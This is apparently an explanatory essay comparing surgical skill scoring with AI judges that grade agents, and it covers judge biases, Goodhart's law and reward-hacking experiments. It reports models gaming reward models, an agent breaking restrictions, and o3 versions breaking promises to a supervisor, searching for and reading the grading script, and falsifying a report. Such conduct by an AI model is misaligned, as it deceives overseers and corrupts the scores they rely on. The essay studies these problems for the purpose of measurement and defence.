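GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the strongest current models may do far better. But given the gap between 61.5 and 7.2 percent, a developer can't assume that a model that can judge success can also judge side effects. Part of the gap exists because side effects are rare, but they will be rare in most real uses too.

None of the three questions is about whether the agent broke a rule. The question about side effects comes closest, but it covers *unnecessary* actions, and getting around a restriction may be the only way to reach the data. An agent that did what Claude did could get perfect marks on all three for achieving the goal, taking no unnecessary steps and not repeating itself.

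A judge could catch this only if it were given the rule. Anthropic thinks that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures in its evaluations, and a judge could check an agent's actions against the same limits. But a judge may overlook even written instructions. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the cereal but never bought it, and the judge recorded a purchase. A judge could similarly overlook a prohibition such as "do not submit the form".

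### Testing a judge for style bias

Navasardyan and colleagues list three known biases of AI models that judge text. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. Self-preference is a preference for text the model itself produced. Neat formatting or a confident tone could also bias a model's judgments.

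As with automated surgical scorers, high agreement with people doesn't rule out such biases, because the people may share them. Lù and colleagues cite a study in which a GPT-4 judge agreed with more than 80 percent of human votes on which chatbot answer was better. But the voters may also have favored longer answers.

An experiment can separate style from quality, as the playback-speed experiments did for surgical videos. A developer would take an agent's report on its work and write a second version that is longer but adds no information. Other versions could add headings and bullet points, or replace "this probably worked" with "this worked". The trajectory would stay the same. If the judge scored each version separately, any consistent difference would be bias. (A change in confidence is only a matter of style if the evidence doesn't favor one wording. An agent that hasn't checked its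 work should say "probably".)

In a test of this kind, Guan and colleagues showed GPT-4V a video of a good performance alongside its mirror image and asked which was better. The two were equally good, but GPT-4V gave that answer only 3.7 percent of the time. Otherwise it rated one version perfect and reported a nonexistent flaw in the other. It also never gave the correct answer when both videos showed the same fault. But when one video was better, it chose correctly 95.6 percent of the time.

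Using a model to compare two performances can therefore work well when they differ but produce a baseless ranking when they don't. This is a problem for tracking small improvements, because the output will name a winner either way. Guan and colleagues did not report whether GPT-4V usually favored the first video. A developer can check for this bias by running every pair in both orders and counting a pair as a tie if the winner changes.

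Length needs a different correction, because swapping the order doesn't make a long report shorter. One method is to fit a model that separates the effect of length from the rest of the judge's preference:

log-odds that the judge prefers agent A = q + b × d

Here d is how much longer A's report is than B's, in hundreds of words, b is the effect of length, and q is the preference that would remain if the reports were equally long. Suppose q is 0.2, b is 0.4 and A's reports are 200 words longer. The log-odds are then 1.0, so the judge prefers A 73 percent of the time. With d set to 0, the figure falls to 55 percent, so most of A's apparent lead came from length.

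This correction can also remove credit that an agent deserves. If A's reports are longer because it ran more tests and described them, length is partly a sign of better work. Researchers face the same difficulty when they adjust surgical scores for how long an operation took. It is best to estimate b from pairs of reports that differ only in length, since the reports in each pair can't differ in quality.

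Smooth motion can mislead a judge of robot videos, much as a confident tone can. *MiraBench* (2026) examined 210 videos that a model generated to predict how a robot would carry out an instruction. Raters judged the motion quality good or excellent in 60 percent of the videos, but rated the overall sense of the video that highly in only 21 percent. The robot failed at the task in 146 videos, most often because it jittered in place. Some of the failed videos had excellent motion quality because the arm moved smoothly, even though it never approached its target, so a judge that rewarded smoothness would score them highly.

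Lee and colleagues used a technique that can identify judges that score only smoothness. They took videos of successful attempts and changed only the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot, for example, counts as a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. The motion is identical in both cases, so a judge that scores only smoothness will give both the same mark. Nobody has to film new failures, but the technique tests only whether the judge detects the wrong result, not whether it would detect a robot doing the right task roughly.

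### How grading agents differs from grading surgeons

A surgeon operates on each patient's problem once, and no two patients are alike, so comparing surgeons requires risk adjustment to account for harder cases. A developer can give two software agents the same task from the same starting point, so that comparison doesn't need risk adjustment.

The developer can also repeat the task many times. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, then 3,000 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. No surgeon could provide that many comparable operations. Physical robots fall in between, because each attempt takes time and someone has to reset the scene. Navasardyan and colleagues report that researchers typically compare robots on 20 to 30 real attempts. With 25 attempts per robot, less than a third of studies would find a statistically significant difference between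 a robot that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 70 percent of the time.

Repeating a task can cause harm. Some of Claude's unintended actions took place during evaluations, and an agent run 3,000 times on a live website could submit thousands of false forms. A simulated website avoids that problem, but it may not contain the loophole that the agent would find on the real one.

Developers can also check many outcomes at once, usually within seconds. A surgical registry records a limited list of complications, some weeks later, whereas a computer can log every file an agent changed, every form it submitted and every address it contacted. For a rule such as "do not use link-shortening services", a simple search of the log is more dependable than an AI judge's reading of the whole trajectory. Like a surgical error list, the search catches only what someone thought to look for. Adding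 checks also adds false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks is wrong in 1 percent of clean runs, about 18 percent of those runs will trigger at least one false alarm.

A surgical video shows the work without the surgeon's commentary, but an agent's trajectory usually includes text explaining what the agent is doing. This text can sway a judge even when it is wrong.

The judge and the agent may also have similar training, or even be the same model, which might lead the judge to favor work that resembles its own. Lù and colleagues' figures allow a rough check because GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the agents. Averaged over three benchmarks, the GPT-4o judge overstated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by about 4 percentage points, Claude's by 6 and Qwen2.5-VL's by 11. These figures show no sign of favoritism, but three benchmarks are too few to rule it out.

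Errors that an agent and its judge share are harder to detect than favoritism. If both misread a web page in the same way, the judge will approve the agent's mistake. Using a judge from another company may not solve this. FailBench measured how far models' errors overlapped by dividing the number of attempts that both models got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The overlap was 0.27 for its two best models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, and 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the models' errors had been independent, the overlaps would have been only about 0.14 and 0.17, respectively.

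Some of this overlap probably comes from videos that are hard for anyone to judge rather than from similar training. Either way, the overlap limits what a developer gains by adding judges. When Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of the three best models, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, at about three times the cost. The vote scored 0.55 on assembly tasks.

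## What happens when people or agents are trained to raise the score

A score that predicts outcomes well may still be a poor target for training. The researchers in Michigan and Illinois who linked ratings to complications weren't trying to change how anyone operated, whereas a coach or an AI developer tries to raise the score and hopes that outcomes will improve as a result.

### A score for care and speed

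Imagine a rubric that gives up to 10 points for care and up to 10 for speed. Only care affects patients. The complication rate is 20 percent, minus 2 percentage points for each point of care. Surgeons usually improve at both with experience:

| Surgeon | Care | Speed | Total score | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16% |
| Mid-career | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| Senior | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4% |

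The total score predicts complications perfectly here, although half of it measures something that makes no difference to patients.

Suppose the junior surgeon has 12 hours to practice, and each hour adds either 0.5 points for speed or 0.1 points for care. Spending all 12 hours on speed raises the total score to 10, the same as the mid-career surgeon's, but leaves the complication rate at 16 percent. Spending them on care raises the total only to 5.2 but lowers the complication rate to 13.6 percent. A coach who looked only at scores would recommend the speed drills. If each point gained in speed also lowered care by 0.1 points, the drills would still raise the total to 9.4, but the complication rate would rise to 17.2 percent.

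The score predicted complications because care and speed had improved together. The drills improved only speed, so the score became a worse predictor even though nobody cheated. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. AI researchers use the term reward hacking when a model raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. The damage depends on which skills are easy to improve. If care had been as easy to practice as speed, aiming for the score would have done patients no harm.

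### Coaching surgeons

In video-based coaching, a trainee reviews a recording of their own work with comments from an expert. *Video Killed the Radio Star* (Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 randomized trials with 382 participants. Coached trainees scored 0.71 standard deviations higher on skill than the control groups (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), which puts the average coached trainee above about 76 percent of the controls.

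Coaching raises scores, but some of the benefit may come from extra teaching of any kind. When the controls received training videos, lecture slides or similar material, the difference between the coached and control groups was not statistically significant. In one small trial with medical students, the coached group thought they had improved more than the controls did, while independent faculty saw more improvement in the controls. Neither difference was significant.

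The review doesn't show whether coaching helped patients. Its main measure was the skill score, and others included how useful trainees found the coaching and how long they took to complete the task. Eleven of the trials used simulated tasks. The other four involved real operations but had only 62 trainees between them. A trial would need about 2,700 operations, or more than 40 for each of those trainees, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in complications from 10 to 7 percent. In the uncontrolled study of five urologists described earlier, some complications became less common although scores barely changed.

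Automated feedback also raises scores. *Educational Impact of Automated Feedback Systems in Surgical Training* (Godbole, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies with 814 trainees, all in simulation. In the six studies that could be combined, trainees who received feedback did 0.81 standard deviations better than those who received none. The review gives two confidence intervals for this figure, 0.45 to 1.00 in the abstract and 0.35 to 1.40 in the results. It also gives two figures for how much feedback shortened the path of trainees' instruments, 41 percent in one place and about 15 percent in another.

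A shorter path is weak evidence of better surgery when the system has given trainees feedback on how efficiently they move, because they may have learned only to do what it measures. The review also found that trainees used less force, which is more encouraging because too much force can injure tissue.

Matching a human expert is a harder test for an AI tutor. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combined four simulation studies with 268 participants. Some studies replaced the expert with AI, and others used AI to support the expert. Trainees with AI tutoring scored 0.20 points higher on a seven-point version of OSATS (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the result depended heavily on one study with a high risk of bias. These trainees also reported more mental effort that didn't help them learn.

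The review included scores from ICEMS, an AI system that rates performance from simulator data and can also tutor. Human ratings rose slightly, while ICEMS scores did not differ significantly. If trainees had been gaming the AI, we would expect ICEMS scores to have risen more than human ratings, so the results are reassuring, but only mildly because there were so few trainees.

### Using scores to admit surgeons to a trial

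People have more reason to aim for a score when something depends on it. ROMIO, a UK trial in cancer patients, compared open removal of the esophagus with a partly keyhole version. *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions* (Blencowe, King and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial used video scores to check surgeons before they joined its main phase. New surgeons had to submit two unedited videos. Assessors scored the videos from 1 to 5 on each of five OSATS items and a sixth item for technical safety, and expected a fully qualified surgeon to get at least 3 on each.

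Thirty of the 31 new surgeons sent two videos, and the trial's organizers let the remaining surgeon operate under supervision. The organizers had also wanted videos of open surgery, but they dropped this requirement because filming it was too difficult. So they checked surgeons' technique in only one of the two operations they were comparing.

About 91 percent of the item scores were 3 or higher. Of the 53 scores below 3, 21 were for time and motion and 6 were for technical safety. If surgeons had practiced to pass, economy of movement would have been an obvious place to start, whether or not it made their patients safer.

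In the trial, a low score didn't mean automatic failure. One assessor gave a video a 1 for both respect for tissue and technical safety. A second gave it 2 and 3, and a third, more experienced assessor gave it 4 and 3. After a discussion, the organizers took no further action. With a strict cutoff, the result would have depended on which assessor watched the video, and just over half of the videos had only one assessor.

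As in the Michigan and Illinois studies, surgeons chose which videos to send. The organizers excluded one because someone had edited it extensively. During the trial itself, surgeons filled in a form after each operation and photographed the key steps. The forms consistently showed those steps as more fully completed than the photographs did, although only 15 percent of the sets of photographs were complete. A certifying board that scored submitted videos, or a hospital that used them to decide who may operate, would face the same problems, and surgeons would have more to gain from sending a flattering case.

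### Training an agent on a critic's score

Developers can turn an AI critic's score into a reward through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Many recent experiments use a method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt is compared with the others:

strength of the push = (attempt's score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

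If three attempts score 0.60 and a fourth scores higher, training reinforces the fourth with a weight of 1.73, whether it scored 0.80 or 0.62. A judge's slight preference for confident wording can therefore have a large effect when the attempts are otherwise equally good, and training may repeat that effect thousands of times.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

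judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in scoring tend to cancel out over many attempts, but bias shifts scores in the same direction each time. If exploiting that bias is easier than improving quality, training can raise the score while quality stays the same or falls.

### Rewarding steps or results

A developer can reward only the result, such as a correct answer, or also reward the steps that led to it. Early comparisons used math problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues. They found that rewarding only results needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on steps greatly reduced reasoning errors. This made step rewards look promising, because they can catch a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

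Palandye and colleagues repeated the comparison with a very small language model and grade-school math problems. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and checked whether the reasoning was valid on 45.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
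| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Results only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% results | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding steps gave the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. The model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, even though many individual calculations were right. The abstract describes this reasoning as better, but the paper's table shows the opposite. Adding a small reward for results nearly tripled the share of valid reasoning and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. The validity figures are rough because they come from only 45 problems.

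Those step rewards came from checking calculations against known solutions. When no reference solution exists, developers can use a process reward model, an AI model trained to score reasoning steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition math problems using only scores from process reward models. With the Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the language model never got more than 4 percent of the problems right. With a reward model from the Qwen family, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop, which scored well because the reward model checked for mistakes and an answer with no math contains none.

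Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the gain with Skywork came from style. They had the trained model's solutions reworded without changing the math, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so the wording accounted for 43 percent of the gain. Yet in an earlier test on ordinary solutions, rewording had lowered the scores from a larger version of Skywork by only 0.02 on average. Testing a judge on ordinary solutions can therefore understate how much style will affect its scores once a model is trained to raise them.

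The problems in the experiment were probably too hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of earning a high score through sound reasoning. A more capable model might have improved its reasoning as well. But *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also concludes that step rewards are easier to exploit than rewards based on checked results, because a model can add wordy, useless steps.

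Developers of coding agents now often combine the two kinds of reward. In *Orchard* (2026), hidden tests check an agent's code, and an AI judge separately scores seven aspects of how the agent worked. The judge must not penalize the agent for not running the hidden tests. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) limits the process reward so that every passing attempt still earns more than any failing one. For example, passing attempts might earn between 0.6 and 1, and failing attempts between 0 and 0.4.

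With this limit, an agent can't make up for broken code by looking careful. But when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the differences in reward come entirely from the judge's view of the process, so style can still affect which attempts training encourages. The limit also depends on the tests, which may not detect that an agent ignored a restriction.

### When models train on rubric scores

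Many tasks have no answer that a computer can check. For these, developers often give an AI judge a rubric and use the total score as the reward. Several experiments in 2026 tracked both this kind of score and a separate measure that was not used in training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions using rubrics that listed many separate points a good answer should cover. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters covered more of these points but did much worse on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

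The researchers could predict this problem before training the model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Harmless rewording changed it by about 1 point. As in the example of care and speed, the model could gain more reward from something easy than from what mattered most.

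The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. They also added to each group a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that would cancel its credit. The trained model covered more of the rubric, and its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Rubric training went better for writing and everyday dialogue, where two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained models.

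In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rewards from a cheap AI judge and had a stronger AI judge grade the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but after about 240 steps the stronger judge's scores began to fall while the training judge's kept rising. A training judge that was too strict or too generous by a constant amount couldn't explain this, because its scores would have fallen too.

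| Experiment | Score that rose in training | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, math | Judge's score: about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Correct answers: never above 4% |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | Rubric coverage: 26.6 to 32.1 | Physicians' criteria: 54.1 to 26.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Training judge: up to 72% | Stronger judge: peak of 31.2%, later average of 28.2% |
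| Yang and colleagues, science | Training judge: kept rising | Stronger judge: peak of 67.5%, about 46% at the end |

All of these separate measures except the math answers also relied on AI judges, even where physicians had written the criteria. The measures are better evidence than the training score, but they can't replace doctors' judgment or patient outcomes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of the problem. The first is that the judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. They measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. During training on medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with a stronger one.

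In the second case, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 86 percent of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78 percent when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to mistakes it should avoid.

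Rubric scores can also bunch at the top. In one training run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41 percent of cases. Tied scores provide no signal for training the model to produce better answers. Some high scores went to answers that merely claimed to be correct.

### Models that try to please the grader

A model may learn a particular trick, such as naming extra medical items. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to help its user whenever the grader rewards helpful work.

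The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies behave as the grader supposedly prefers, their beliefs about the grader are probably driving that behavior.

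Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The first tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Training made much less difference when two of those other sources conflicted with each other. This suggests that later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

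Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep its promise. The model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

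The increase in reward-seeking was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. All the o3 versions came from a single training run, and the finding may not apply to models with safety training. But two other models also became more responsive to the grader after training that taught them to cheat on tests. In one, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

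### How to keep a score useful

The simplest precaution is to check the score regularly against a measure that training doesn't use, and stop when the two diverge. In Yang and colleagues' results on science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200. A developer who stopped there would have had a much better model than one who relied on the training judge and continued to step 600. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word, which is affordable for occasional checks.

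Real outcomes make a better check, but they are scarce. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) used records of coding agents working with real users. Of about 152,000 segments of work, only 6 percent could be linked to whether someone accepted the code, and 4 percent to whether the code stayed in use. That still left thousands of examples. A surgical program that coached its trainees toward higher scores would need years to collect as many patient outcomes.

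Using several judges makes it harder to exploit one judge's mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining judges that fail in different ways, since Skywork often noticed when a solution belonged to another problem and the Qwen judge often didn't. They did not test this in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only to check the results, so their study doesn't show what happens when a model trains on a panel's scores. Adding judges may not help much, though, because the weak and strong judges in that study made nearly the same mix of mistakes, even though the weak one made about seven times as many. Extra judges also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

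Yang and colleagues tested hiding some of the criteria by removing a random selection from the reward at each step, so that no single trick would raise the reward every time. When they removed about half, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4 percent on science questions, compared with 50.4 percent when all the criteria were used, and 30.1 percent on medical questions, compared with 28.2 percent. But the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without the change. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than removing criteria did.

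Criteria kept out of training altogether are more useful for checking, as the physicians' criteria were, but they have to stay secret. Some of the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested searched for the grading script and read it.

The most cautious option is to use scores only for feedback. A surgical trainee would discuss a low score with a supervisor but wouldn't pass or fail because of it. A developer would use a critic's comments to find the cause of a problem but wouldn't use the score as a reward. This removes much of the incentive to game the score, but the evidence for this approach is indirect. The coaching reviews don't compare trainees who knew that a score would count with trainees who knew it wouldn't. In the AI experiments, the decline showed up in the ratings of judges that weren't used in training. Even when scores are used only for feedback, a model that has learned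 to produce what graders tend to favor may do the same for a critic that has never been part of its reward.
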